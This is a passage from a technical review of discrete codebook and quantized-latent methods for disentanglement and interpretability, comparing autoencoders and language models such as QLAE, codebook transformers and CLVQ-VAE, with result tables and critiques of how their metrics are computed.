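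In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) describe a quantized-latent autoencoder (QLAE), which gives each dimension of its latent vector a separate codebook of ten numbers. The quantization layer rounds each dimension to the nearest number in its codebook. For Shapes3D, the latent vector has 12 dimensions, twice the number of factors, so the layer can produce 10¹² different outputs from 120 stored numbers. Hsu and colleagues also trained the model with unusually high weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simple solutions.

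Their main measure, InfoM, resembles purity but applies to a whole dimension instead of a single code. It starts from the information that a dimension gives about each factor, as a share of that factor's entropy. For each dimension, it divides the largest of these values by their sum. The average over dimensions, r, is then rescaled for n factors:

InfoM = (r − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

If a dimension has a value of 0.6 for wall colour, 0.2 for object type and zero for the other four factors of Shapes3D, the ratio is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and the score is 0.70. Scores range from 0 for a dimension that is equally informative about all six factors to 1 for a dimension that is informative about only one.

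| Model | InfoM, average of four datasets | InfoM, Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| β-VAE (continuous, with a penalty on information) | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| QLAE | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| QLAE, one codebook shared by all dimensions | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| QLAE without weight decay | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The VQ-VAE in this table has many contests too. It divides its latent representation into as many parts as QLAE has dimensions, and picks a code for each part from a shared codebook of 512 vectors. Its lower score must therefore have a cause other than the number of contests, such as the use of vectors instead of single numbers. Weight decay also mattered a good deal. A VQ-VAE with weight decay came closer to QLAE and beat it on one dataset, by 0.74 to 0.71. Hsu and colleagues play this down because they scored the VQ-VAE by which codes won and not by the vectors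 themselves, but that is the right way to score it for someone who wants to read the codes.

InfoM can be high even when a single code has several meanings. For example, a dimension could encode only wall colour while each of its ten values covers several colours. Some factors in these datasets have up to 40 values, and QLAE represented them with several dimensions together, so a single value of one dimension could not identify a factor's value.

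### Why a grid might help

In QLAE, the possible outputs form a grid, and changing one stored number moves every output that uses it. Hsu and colleagues argue that this encourages the decoder to give each number a consistent meaning. In an ordinary codebook, changing one vector affects only the inputs assigned to it.

*Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations* (Friede, Reimers and colleagues, 2023) offers a related explanation. A standard variational autoencoder is trained to keep its latents close to a round Gaussian distribution, which looks the same after any rotation. This constraint therefore doesn't favour putting colour on one axis and shape on another over mixing them. Discrete latents lie on a grid, which does change when rotated, so its axes have a special role.

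These explanations are plausible, but Hsu and colleagues say they do not understand why their method works as well as it does. They also worry that it may suit the benchmarks too well, because the factors in those datasets and the model's latents both take discrete values.

Later work suggests that the coarseness of the grid matters. In *Tripod*, Hsu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned numbers with finite scalar quantization, using 12 levels per dimension. They also added penalties for statistical dependence between dimensions and for interactions between dimensions in the decoder. The average InfoM was 0.78, against 0.68 for their own version of QLAE. It fell to 0.56 when they increased the levels from 12 to 144, but only to 0.70 or 0.73 when they removed one of the penalties instead. The model with the finer grid still chose one level per dimension, but each choice could carry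 7.2 bits instead of 3.6. The other settings stayed the same, so a version tuned for 144 levels might have done better.

*Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (Baykal, Kandemir and Unal, 2024) lets us compare the effects of quantization and of a penalty for dependence. In its model, all quantized dimensions share one list of numbers. The scores below are for DCI disentanglement, which has the same purpose as InfoM but relies on models trained to predict the factors from the latents.

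| Latents | Shapes3D | Isaac3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous (β-VAE) | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Continuous, with the penalty | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Quantized | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Quantized, with the penalty | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

On the two sets of computer-generated images, quantization helped at least as much as the penalty did, and combining the two worked best. On the robot photographs, quantization alone did not help, although Baykal and colleagues describe discrete models as better on all three datasets. The combination also scored highest on the photographs by this measure, but its InfoM score was 0.33, below the β-VAE's 0.39.

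Small differences in scores mean little in this literature, because the same method's score can vary widely between papers. On Shapes3D, QLAE has an InfoM of 0.95 in its original paper, 0.86 in *Tripod* and 0.71 in the comparison by Baykal and colleagues.

Methods without a codebook can also achieve such gains. In *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) kept their latents continuous. Their training method, Cliff, rewards sharp edges in the distribution of each latent, at positions that don't depend on the other latents. It is based on a theorem that if the true factors have such edges, a model can recover which cell of the grid formed by those edges an input belongs to, but not its exact position inside the cell, even after a smooth distortion has mixed the factors. On Shapes3D, Cliff scored 0.80 on DCI disentanglement, compared with 0.70 for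 a β-VAE. *Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2026) uses a prior that groups latents into blocks, and reports the highest average on the same measure among the autoencoders it compares.

Some discrete representations also work better than others. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) turns each image into a message of several symbols. On Shapes3D, this method scored well above both the continuous models and an earlier discrete one, but its results on MPI3D were mixed. So part of the benefit seems to come from organising the representation along separate axes, which quantization encourages but doesn't guarantee.

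### Discreteness or many small contests?

The most direct evidence on this question comes from scenes with several objects. *Neural Language of Thought Models* (Wu, Lee and Ahn, 2024) uses an attention mechanism to give each object its own vector. The model splits this vector into blocks and selects one code for each block from that block's own codebook, which all the objects share. Ideally, one codebook would hold colours and another shapes. In one of the paper's datasets, with 3 shapes, 137 colours and 2 materials, these properties would then take 142 codes instead of one for each of the 822 combinations.

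The blocks specialised to some extent. In a test scene, changing the code in one block changed an object's colour but not its shape, size or position, apart from a few glitches such as a vanishing cylinder. Another block mixed size with position, perhaps because nearer objects look bigger.

SysBinder, an earlier model, has similar blocks but no codebooks, so comparing it with this model helps show what discreteness adds. Wu and colleagues trained a small network on each model's representations to find the odd one out among four objects, then tested it on colours and shapes absent from that training. Accuracy was 99.1% with the code vectors, 67.6% with SysBinder's continuous vectors and 46.8% with only the codes' index numbers. Wu and colleagues suggest that fixed vectors make it easier to check whether two objects share a property. Index numbers leave out the similarity between vectors, which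 can show that two different codes both stand for blue.

The advantage did not carry over to a harder task, which required the network to combine the shapes, colours and materials of all the objects in a scene. The code vectors scored 71.2% on new combinations, compared with 70.1% for SysBinder. On familiar combinations, they scored 75.9%, compared with 79.6% for SysBinder.

Changing the number of blocks had a much larger effect. To measure it, Wu and colleagues trained a second network to generate new scenes as sequences of codes. They then inspected 128 images for each setting and counted how many followed the dataset's rule that exactly one object has a property no other object shares.

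| Blocks per object | Correct scenes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 75.8% |
| 8 | 75.0% |
| 16 | 55.5% |
| 32 | 54.7% |

All of these models are discrete, so discreteness alone was not enough. Wu and colleagues suspect that the drop beyond eight blocks occurred because the second network was too small to handle the longer sequences. With four or more blocks, the model could at least separate the objects.

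The comparison still confounds the number of choices with capacity. One choice among 64 codes carries at most 6 bits per object, while eight choices carry up to 48. Wu and colleagues also tried one block with other codebook sizes, and the model still could not rebuild the images correctly. But a single choice would need 2⁴⁸ codes, or about 280 trillion, to match the capacity of eight blocks, so nobody can run the experiment that would separate the two explanations at this scale.

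## Training experiments: language models that compute through codebooks

Ordinary text has no list of known features to check codes against, and the next word can depend on topic, grammar and tone at once. Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to two language models trained on such text. The smaller has one layer and 21 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by a language model. The larger, Pythia 410M, has 24 layers and 410 million parameters, and they trained it further on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They added the codebooks to each already trained model, then trained the model and codebooks together.

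The main results for these models don't test a single winner, because every codebook has at least eight winning codes. Tamkin and colleagues also trained a one-layer k = 1 model on the children's stories and plotted how often its codes won, but they report no loss or accuracy for it.

### The cost in performance

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.41 is what a model would get if it gave the correct token a probability of about 1/11 every time, since e^2.41 ≈ 11. Accuracy is how often the model's top guess is right. The table gives both for the larger model. The third column gives the total capacity of the codebooks in one layer, calculated with the earlier formula and assuming 10,000 codes per codebook.

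| Where the codebooks are | Winning codes | Maximum bits per layer | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | – | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| Nowhere (smaller model, 160M parameters) | – | – | 2.72 | 46.75% |
| Attention heads | 8 per head | 1,456 | 2.74 | 46.68% |
| Attention heads | 64 per head | about 8,900 | 2.55 | 48.44% |
| MLP blocks | 100 per block | 804 | 3.03 | 42.47% |
| MLP blocks, 16 grouped codebooks | 64 per group | about 8,900 | 2.57 | 48.46% |

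With eight winning codes per attention head, the loss rose to 2.74, which is like choosing among 15 tokens instead of 11. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters did about as well after training on the same articles. Adding the codebooks therefore raised the loss about as much as removing three-fifths of the model's parameters.

Allowing 64 codes per head recovered about half of the loss but left hardly any bottleneck. Each head outputs 64 numbers, so the codebook sums as many codes as the head has outputs. Those codes can carry up to 554 bits, more than twice the 256 bits needed to store the head's output at 4 bits per number. The grouped MLP version has an equally weak bottleneck, with 64 winning codes for each chunk of 64 numbers.

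In these four codebook models, the loss falls as the maximum number of bits rises, and the two models with the same maximum have almost equal losses. Four models are too few to establish a rule, especially since attention heads and MLP blocks have different functions. With a single winning code (k = 1), the maximum would be only 14 bits for an MLP block, or 224 for a layer's 16 heads together. Both are far below any maximum in the table, so there is little reason to expect that k = 1 would raise the loss only slightly. Each model also quantizes only the attention heads or only the MLP blocks, leaving the other half of the layer continuous.

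The children's stories were easier. Tamkin and colleagues started from a one-layer model with a loss of 1.82, which fell to 1.57 when they trained it further without codebooks. That further-trained model is the fairer baseline for the codebook models, which had losses of 1.57 with 100 codes per MLP block and 1.66 with eight codes per attention head. On this text, the MLP codebooks did not measurably hurt performance, and the attention codebooks lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

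In a summary for the research organisation FAR.AI, Tamkin and colleagues write that accuracy usually falls by less than 5% even when the bottleneck shrinks the information in an activation vector more than 100-fold. The reduction is that large when eight codes replace a vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each (91 bits against 16,384). But in the attention version of the larger model, each group of eight codes replaces only 64 numbers, so the reduction is about 11-fold. Accuracy in that version fell by 3.8 percentage points.

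Codebooks also slow the model down. In Tamkin and colleagues' test, the 410M model generated 14.8 tokens per second without codebooks and 4.6 with them. FAISS, a software library that finds nearby vectors quickly, raised this to 7.2, about half the original speed. A 70M model slowed from 57.5 tokens per second to 27.9, or to 37.4 with FAISS. The models slow down because every head compares its output with 10,000 codes, and the larger model's 384 attention codebooks contain about 246 million numbers, more than half as many as the model itself. Tamkin and colleagues expect better software to reduce the slowdown.

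### Why the model has to change

Tamkin and colleagues also tested how much of this performance depends on training the model along with its codes. The table gives next-token accuracy with codebooks on the attention heads.

| Training | Children's stories, 1 layer | Wikipedia, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a trained model, then train everything | 57.91% | 46.16% |
| Start from random weights, then train everything | 55.67% | 38.53% |
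| Freeze the trained model, train the codebooks to predict the next token | 47.08% | 31.22% |
| Freeze the trained model, train the codebooks to copy its activations | 51.73% | 28.35% |

The original models scored 56.22% and 50.52%. On Wikipedia text, adding codebooks to a frozen model therefore lowered the score by 19 percentage points at best, compared with about 4 when the model could adapt. As in the state-machine experiment, the network evidently learns to produce activations that a few codes can represent.

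The result for random weights is harder to interpret because that model had to learn English from Wikipedia articles alone, while Pythia had already trained on a much larger collection of text. Some of the 8-point gap probably comes from this difference in training rather than the codebooks. Training a model from random weights without codebooks would help separate the two effects.

With the model frozen, codes trained to predict the next token worked better on Wikipedia than codes trained to copy activations, but worse on the children's stories. This makes it less likely that training on prediction error alone leads codes to capture the distinctions that later layers use. However, Tamkin and colleagues did not tune the settings for each variant, so a poorly chosen learning rate could also explain the difference.

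### What the codes respond to

Some codes have easily recognisable patterns. One code in the larger model wins on the names of months after a preposition, as in "in August". Others win on years in the 2000s, on units of area such as square miles, and on names that begin with B. The children's-story model has codes for negative emotions, dialogue that begins with "you", and fire.

Some of these descriptions are much narrower than others. The month code combines a meaning with a grammatical position, so other codes must represent months in other positions. The fire code is far broader. It wins on "fire" and "lighters", but also on "bottles" and "always" in passages about fire, so it seems to track the topic of a passage more than the meaning of a word.

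A few examples can't show how common readable codes are among the 3.84 million in the attention version of the larger model. On a project page, Tamkin and colleagues say that many of that model's codes look uninterpretable at a glance. They hope more effort or better training will make more of them readable.

To measure how well codes capture meaning, Tamkin and colleagues chose codes with simple patterns and wrote a regular expression, or rule for searching text, for each one. For example, the rule for years beginning with 2 looks for a 2 followed by three more digits. They then compared each code's precision with that of the best neuron in the whole network, matching the two for recall as in the state-machine experiment. On average, the codes' precision was over 30% higher.

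The rule for countries leaves out some countries and spellings, so the true precision of both codes and neurons is probably higher. A more serious problem is that Tamkin and colleagues wrote the rules to fit codes that already looked meaningful. They acknowledge that this might slightly favour the codes, and argue that searching every neuron for the best match partly makes up for it. But the search can't remove the bias completely, because nobody looked for neurons with clear patterns and then searched for codes to match them.

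The comparison also doesn't show how many cases a code misses, because the neuron is set to catch the same share. If a code for months catches only a third of them, the neuron's threshold is set to catch a third too, and the code can still win with near-perfect precision. These codebooks have eight winners, so one code can specialise in months while the other seven represent the rest of the context, whereas a single winner would have to represent everything.

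### Steering by forcing codes on

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether codes affect the output by forcing them on while the model generated text. To find codes for a topic, they first looked for ones that were selected on more than half of the tokens in some passage, since a topic usually spans more than one word. They then read other passages where these codes were selected and kept the codes whose passages were consistently about the same topic. This gave 18 codes for football.

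To steer the model, they forced these codes on at every token of the prompt and every new token, in two ways. The milder version replaces only the weakest of a head's eight winning codes, or the weakest few if the head has several codes for the topic. The other seven or so still carry what the head would have passed on. The stronger version replaces all eight with copies of one topic code, which erases everything else in that head's output. It also steers more strongly, because eight copies of one vector have a longer sum than eight vectors of the same length that point in different directions.

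The table gives the share of texts from the larger model that mentioned each topic.

| Topic | No steering | Topic codes replace the weakest | Topic code replaces all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

In the children's-story model, the milder version alone raised every topic's rate to between 65% (dragons) and 100% (fire). The topic often appeared many words after the start, at a point where it fitted the story. When the Wikipedia model was steered towards video games and given the prompt "The war was fought", it described the war as part of a game that received critical acclaim. In a later version of the paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, Tamkin and colleagues also steered the gender of pronouns.

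The steering scores are rough. Tamkin and colleagues counted a text as on topic if it contained certain keywords. For video games the only keyword was "game", so an article about a football game would count. The keywords for princesses were "prince", "crown", "king" and "castle". Since "princess" is not on the list, the search presumably matches parts of words, so "king" would also match "looking". That may be why 40% of the children's stories counted as being about princesses without any steering. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that each result is based on about 40 texts, so a score near 50% could easily be off by 10 points or more.

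Keywords also don't measure writing quality. Tamkin and colleagues note that steered stories are often incoherent, although they usually introduce the topic grammatically. In one story steered towards slides, a big cake wants to escape and explore the world, and thinks hard about how to use the slide.

They present steering with codes as simpler than adding a direction to the activations, because there is no strength to choose. This is only partly true here, since deciding whether to replace one code or all eight is also a choice of strength. For football, it made the difference between 47.5% and 95%.

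The 18 football codes were in only eight of the model's 384 heads, and the 18 video-game codes were in only four, so a single codebook often had several codes for the same topic. Some of these may stand for different aspects of football, such as matches and players, but the steering test does not distinguish between them. A researcher who took one of these codes to be the only football code would miss most of the places where the model represents the topic.

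### A new network to interpret

Tamkin and colleagues point out that a codebook model is a new network, usually slightly worse than the original. The large loss when the weights are frozen suggests that training changes the activations a good deal. A code for months in the retrained Pythia is therefore weak evidence about how the original Pythia represents months.

This matters less if people use the codebook model itself, because its codes then describe part of the computation that produces the answers. But users have to accept the lower accuracy and slower generation. Fitting codebooks to a frozen model keeps the original network intact, and the next section covers studies that do this.

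Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, also object that the extra codebook layers slow the model and make it harder to use with standard software, and that Tamkin and colleagues rely mainly on qualitative evidence of interpretability. The second objection is mostly fair. Tamkin and colleagues do report precision and steering scores, but for codes they had selected by reading examples.

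Ferrao and colleagues make units compete only during training. Their small model, also trained on TinyStories, has extra gates that keep the k most relevant units in each part of the network and switch the others off. During training, the model runs both with and without this restriction, and the training objective is the sum of the two losses. They then remove the gates, which leaves an ordinary transformer that runs at full speed.

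This training made the model somewhat easier to interpret on several automated tests, with little effect on performance. For example, fewer connections were needed to explain how the model identifies who receives something in a sentence. Surprisingly, the activations became less sparse overall, and Ferrao and colleagues conclude that specialisation can matter more than having few active units. But without the gates, a finished model can still combine many units, so its neurons don't have the hard on-or-off states that make codes easy to list.

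### Later models with quantized states

No published study appears to have repeated Tamkin and colleagues' experiment on a much larger language model, or to have trained a large language model in which a single code wins in each layer. Later work either uses small models or quantizes only part of what the model computes.

In the closest follow-up, *CodeUnlearn*, Wu, Dossou and Liu (2024) trained T5-small to translate books from English to French through one codebook of 25,000 codes. They placed the codebook after the point where a layer adds the attention output to the residual stream, so that information could not bypass the codes. They report that performance dropped significantly with a single winner, though they give no figure. They used eight codes instead, which raises the most information the codes can carry from about 15 bits to about 102 for each vector of 512 numbers. Their brief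 remark is the most direct evidence so far of how a single winner affects a model of natural language.

Wu and colleagues wanted to make the model forget chosen topics. To find the codes for "love", they took 500 passages containing the word, made a copy of each with an unrelated word in its place, and compared how often each code appeared in the two sets. They then deleted the codes that were significantly more common in the passages with "love". When a code is deleted, the model uses the next most similar one instead. After they deleted codes for the name Julien, the model replaced "Julien" with "M. Rochester" when translating a sentence about him.

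They scored the damage as a share of what the model gained from training, so a 100% drop would wipe out the whole gain. These are the results for BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

| Deleted topic | Codes deleted | Drop on sentences with the word | Drop on other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 137 | 72% | 10% |
| Black | 190 | 85% | 16% |
| Love | 207 | 113% | 38% |
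| Wish | 217 | 145% | 88% |

The deleted codes were clearly more related to the chosen word than to other text. But removing one word took well over a hundred codes, and deleting "wish" damaged unrelated sentences nearly as much as wiping out the training. Deleting "love" also harmed sentences with "like". Wu and colleagues count this as a success because the two words are related, but it could equally mean that the codes were not specific enough. Some codes were probably deleted by accident, since a test with a threshold of 0.05, applied to many codes, will select a few by chance.

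Outside language, *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) reached a more negative conclusion about agents that learn a model of their surroundings in a game called Crafter. The codes in these models were inconsistent, were not guaranteed to be unique, and did little to separate concepts. Eaton and colleagues suggest that vector quantization may be fundamentally insufficient for interpretability. Results from one type of agent in one game can't establish that for language models, but they do show that training a network with a codebook doesn't guarantee readable codes.

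Some larger models use codes but let information bypass them. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConceptLM, which averages the activations of every four tokens and describes the result with grouped codebooks. The model predicts a weighted mixture of codes for the next four tokens and adds it to the ordinary continuous activations. At 1.5 billion parameters, this lowered average perplexity, the effective number of tokens the model is choosing among, from 29.7 to 26.4 on four sets of text. A similar model without discrete codes reached 25.9, although ConceptLM did better at most smaller sizes. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from predicting further ahead. Because information can bypass the codes, the experiment doesn't measure how much a bottleneck would hurt performance.

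The news classifier in *Interpretable by AI Mother Tongue* (Liu, 2025) selects a single code in each layer, but it too adds the code to a continuous vector. Part of its training rewards codes that are tied to one news category. In the paper's example, a basketball headline gets code 227 in both layers, and the classifier labels it as sport. Such codes can be expected to match the categories, since the training uses the category labels to shape them.

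A single winning code seems to work better when it determines where information comes from rather than what the information is. In a transformer, an attention head compares a query with a key at each earlier position to determine how much to read from there. *Transformer-VQ* (Lingle, 2023) replaced each key with one code, so that positions with the same code get the same attention. The content that the head reads from those positions doesn't have to fit into one code. The model was competitive on standard text benchmarks and, with inputs of about 8,000 tokens, ran over three times as fast as a comparable transformer, because it can process positions with the same key together.

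In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) similarly use strict selection for interpretability. Their Discrete Transformer stores its intermediate results as separate numbers. Each component learns which numbers to read, and training gradually narrows the choice to one. Because the parts are so simple, they could turn trained networks into short Python programs, such as one that computes whether the last two inputs differ. This worked about as well as an earlier method for a different type of network. But the tasks were small and algorithmic, and the numbers can still vary continuously, so no single code has to represent a combination of features.

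The largest models that strictly choose one code at a time use the codes for written reasoning. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns a written chain of reasoning into an image, compresses the image into a short series of vectors, and replaces each vector with its nearest code. Language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters then learn to produce these codes before answering, as if they were extra words. On five sets of maths problems, the method was more accurate than earlier ones that reason in continuous vectors, and it made the reasoning up to 20 times shorter.

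A separate decoder can turn the codes back into readable steps, which is useful for checking a model's work. But the decoder reads the whole series of codes at once and is trained to produce plausible reasoning, so readable text doesn't show that any one code has a meaning of its own. Chang and colleagues partly address whether the text is relevant by giving it to a second language model and rewarding the first if the second reaches the right answer. The first model's layers still compute with continuous vectors between codes.

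The best evidence on how much built-in interpretability reduces performance at the scale of billions of parameters comes from a model with no codebook, Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before predicting a token, the model expresses its final activation as a sum of contributions from many concepts, some of them learned from a library of over 33,000 labelled ones. In training runs across a thousandfold range of computing power, this structure reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale, and measures of how well the concepts matched their labels improved.

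Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues can strengthen or weaken a concept to steer the output, much as Tamkin and colleagues do with topic codes. But many concepts can contribute at once and in varying amounts, so the model avoids the two restrictions that hurt performance in a single-winner codebook. The concept module also comes after the transformer's layers, which can still use superposition.

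## Post-hoc studies: codebooks fitted to frozen language models

A researcher can study an existing language model without changing it by recording its activations on a set of texts and training a codebook to reconstruct them. The codes describe the activations but do not replace them, so the model performs as before. The codes miss part of each activation, though, and that part can matter a lot. When Tamkin and colleagues made a frozen model compute with the codes instead of its original activations, accuracy fell by at least 19 percentage points, even with eight codes per attention head. Most studies in this section allow one code per token.

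### From clusters to codes

The approach grew out of clustering. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) grouped the activation vectors that BERT, an early Google language model, produces for words in context, and treated each group as a concept. It used 1,000 groups to avoid any with more than 1,000 tokens or fewer than five different words. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) later used such groups to explain a model's predictions. Both papers used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each vector in its own group and repeatedly merges similar groups.

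K-means is closer to a codebook, since each cluster centre works as a code. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) describes k-means as an autoencoder with one active unit of fixed strength, and shows that sparse autoencoders generalise it by letting the output vary within each region. It also proves that the most accurate autoencoder of this general type combines k-means-like regions with separate directions for each region. Its units would be hard to interpret, because each would stand for something different in every region. Sparse autoencoders give up some accuracy so that each latent can keep the same direction everywhere.

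### What a single centre leaves out

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, measured how well cluster centres rebuild the activations of the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also trained mixtures of factor analysers, which give each region its own ten directions, and compared both methods with publicly available sparse autoencoders. The table gives the mean squared errors, which are comparable only within a row.

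| Model and layer | 1,000 centres | 32,000 centres | 32,000 regions with directions | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 1.530 | 1.104 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 7.629 | 5.966 | 4.477 | 4.595 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

Having 32 times as many centres lowered the error by only 22–29%, as the earlier argument about combinations would suggest. The sparse autoencoders had lower error than plain centres in three of the four rows. Shafran and colleagues write that the autoencoders had the lowest error throughout, but in the row for layer 8 of Llama, the autoencoder's error is more than three times that of the smallest set of centres. That autoencoder may have fitted these activations poorly.

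Whether the local directions matter depends on which variable a researcher is looking for. Shafran and colleagues tested whether they could find the part of an activation that holds a particular variable and change the model's behaviour by intervening on it. For an entity's continent, country and language, region centres alone worked about as well on Gemma as centres with local directions. A version with local directions but only one region also matched the full method, so this task doesn't show that regions are necessary. The method needed both regions and local directions on a multiple-choice task, where the variable points to the position of the right answer. Accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without local directions and to 35% with a single region.

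The centres worked well for steering. Shafran and colleagues moved activations part of the way towards a centre, which is a milder version of forcing a code on. They tested 250 centres chosen at random, so the result doesn't depend on picking codes that already looked meaningful. A language model rated the generated text for fluency and how well it matched a description of the centre. On Gemma, the centres' median score was about twice that of sparse autoencoder latents. On Llama, it was about a third higher on average, despite a weak result at layer 8. Naming the topic in the prompt worked better than steering with either centres or latents.

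A language model classified 61% of 670 centres as sharing a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. For example, happiness and surprise had separate centres in a larger neighbourhood of emotions. This is another case of one feature split over several codes.

### A code that predicts a higher layer

In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced CLVQ-VAE, which uses the activations of a lower layer to predict those of a higher one. Because the residual stream carries much of the same information from layer to layer, they hoped that codes trained across layers would merge the duplicates.

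For each token, an encoder slightly adjusts the lower-layer activation, and the codebook layer replaces the result with one of 400 codes, which carries at most 8.6 bits. A six-layer transformer decoder then predicts the higher-layer activations from the codes for the whole text. During training, the codebook layer samples one of the five nearest codes, with nearer codes more likely to be chosen, and a moving average updates the codes.

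Garg and colleagues tested the method on film reviews labelled positive or negative, online comments labelled toxic or not, and news stories in four categories. They used BERT and its variant RoBERTa, both fine-tuned for each task, as well as Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, which received the task as a prompt.

To test whether a code matters to a prediction, they first used gradients to find the word with the most influence on the model's output. They looked up that word's code, c, and removed its direction from the vector x that represents the whole text:

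x − (x · c / ‖c‖²) c

A small classifier, or probe, then predicted the label from what remained. The lower its accuracy, the more important the code. The table shows the results for film reviews, along with two controls.

| Model | Nothing removed | Random direction removed | Another code removed | Selected code removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 81.9% | 62.0% | 5.9% |
| BERT | 82.5% | 82.4% | 77.6% | 53.1% |
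| Qwen | 87.3% | 87.5% | 70.6% | 61.1% |

Across all models and tasks, CLVQ-VAE gave the lowest accuracy, which is the best result here, in 5 of 12 settings. Hierarchical clustering was best in three, an ordinary VQ-VAE trained on one layer in two, and two kinds of sparse autoencoder in one each.

The selected code also mattered more than a randomly drawn code in 8 of the 9 settings where Garg and colleagues compared the two. However, they weighted the draw toward codes far from the selected one. Those codes probably have less in common with the text, so the comparison may exaggerate how specific the selected code is.

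### Reversed answers are not erased information

The probe with 5.9% accuracy in the table must still be picking up the label. A probe with no information about a review would get about half of the answers right by guessing. Reversing this probe's answers would make about 94% of them right.

This can happen because Garg and colleagues trained the probe on unchanged vectors and did not retrain it after removing the code. Suppose a vector has two parts, the first shared by all texts and the second for sentiment, and a mildly positive review is (10, 1). Its most influential word has a strongly positive code, (10, 2). The formula subtracts about 0.98 times this code and leaves (0.19, −0.96), which the probe classifies as negative. Likewise, a negative review at (10, −1) with the code (10, −2) ends up at (0.19, 0.96). The probe now misclassifies both kinds of review, although a new probe could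 separate them perfectly.

Removing codes can also add information about the label. When Garg and colleagues worked at layer 4 of RoBERTa instead of layer 8, removing codes from the film reviews raised accuracy from 54% to 71%. They suggest that this may have removed noise. The choice of code may also reveal the label, because the code comes from the word that most influenced the model's final prediction. Subtracting one vector from most positive reviews and a different one from most negative reviews would make the two groups easier to tell apart.

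Removing a random direction had almost no effect in most settings, so the codes clearly contain something the probe uses. But the size of the drop doesn't measure how much of the model's information about sentiment the code contains. Retraining the probe after the removal would test that better.

### How much the single code has to carry

CLVQ-VAE's bottleneck is also weaker than one code per token, because its decoder receives the unquantized lower-layer activations as well as the codes. Garg and colleagues included this route so that low-level detail could bypass the codebook, leaving the codes to represent high-level concepts. In an appendix, they compare this design with one whose decoder receives only the codes.

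The stricter version's codes mattered less to the probe in seven of nine settings. For BERT on film reviews, accuracy after removing the selected code was 76% with the stricter version and 53% with the standard one. The stricter version's codes were also more alike in eight of the nine settings, with an average cosine similarity of 0.76 for BERT on film reviews, compared with 0.48 for the standard version. So the method mostly worked better when the single code did not have to hold all the information. Even the stricter decoder reads the codes of neighbouring words, so it can still combine several codes to rebuild one activation.

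In their main comparison with sparse autoencoders, Garg and colleagues removed the directions of the ten most active latents, but only one direction for a code. They also report what happens when they remove a single latent. On the film reviews and news stories, removing the code lowered accuracy more than removing one latent in seven of eight settings. The one large exception was BERT on news, where removing one latent cut accuracy to 31%, while removing the code left it at 65%.

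Removing one or ten latents had almost no effect in Llama and Qwen. Garg and colleagues attribute this to concepts being split over many latents. But removing a code may also have a larger effect than removing latents simply because a code is the average of its cell, so more is taken out of the vector.

### What label purity measures

Garg and colleagues also calculated label purity, the share of a code's tokens that come from texts with its most common label. Average purity was 0.60 to 0.76 on the two tasks with two labels, where chance is 0.50, and 0.35 to 0.47 on the news task, where chance is 0.25.

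The chance level is too low for rarely used codes. If a code wins on only five tokens and each is equally likely to come from a positive or a negative text, its most common label will cover 69% of them on average, and one in 16 such codes will, on average, have a purity of 1. Garg and colleagues excluded only codes with fewer than five tokens. The codes probably do follow the labels, since other tests in the paper support this, but part of the gap could come from small samples.

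A more basic problem is that label purity doesn't measure whether a code has one meaning. A code selected only for commas has a single meaning, but its purity would be close to 0.50 because commas appear in both positive and negative reviews. Purity could also be 1 for a code that mixes three subjects, such as praise for the acting, the music and the plot. Purity measures how closely a code follows the task's labels, which is useful for explaining a classifier's decisions.

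The codes evidently reflect context, since the word "entertainment" gets different codes in different reviews. In a review complaining that a film fails as comic entertainment, it gets code 137, and 91% of that code's tokens come from negative reviews. In a review praising a Tarantino film as over-the-top entertainment, it gets code 73, which is 97% positive. These examples don't show whether code 73 stands for enjoyable entertainment or for approval in general.

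### What judges and readers could tell

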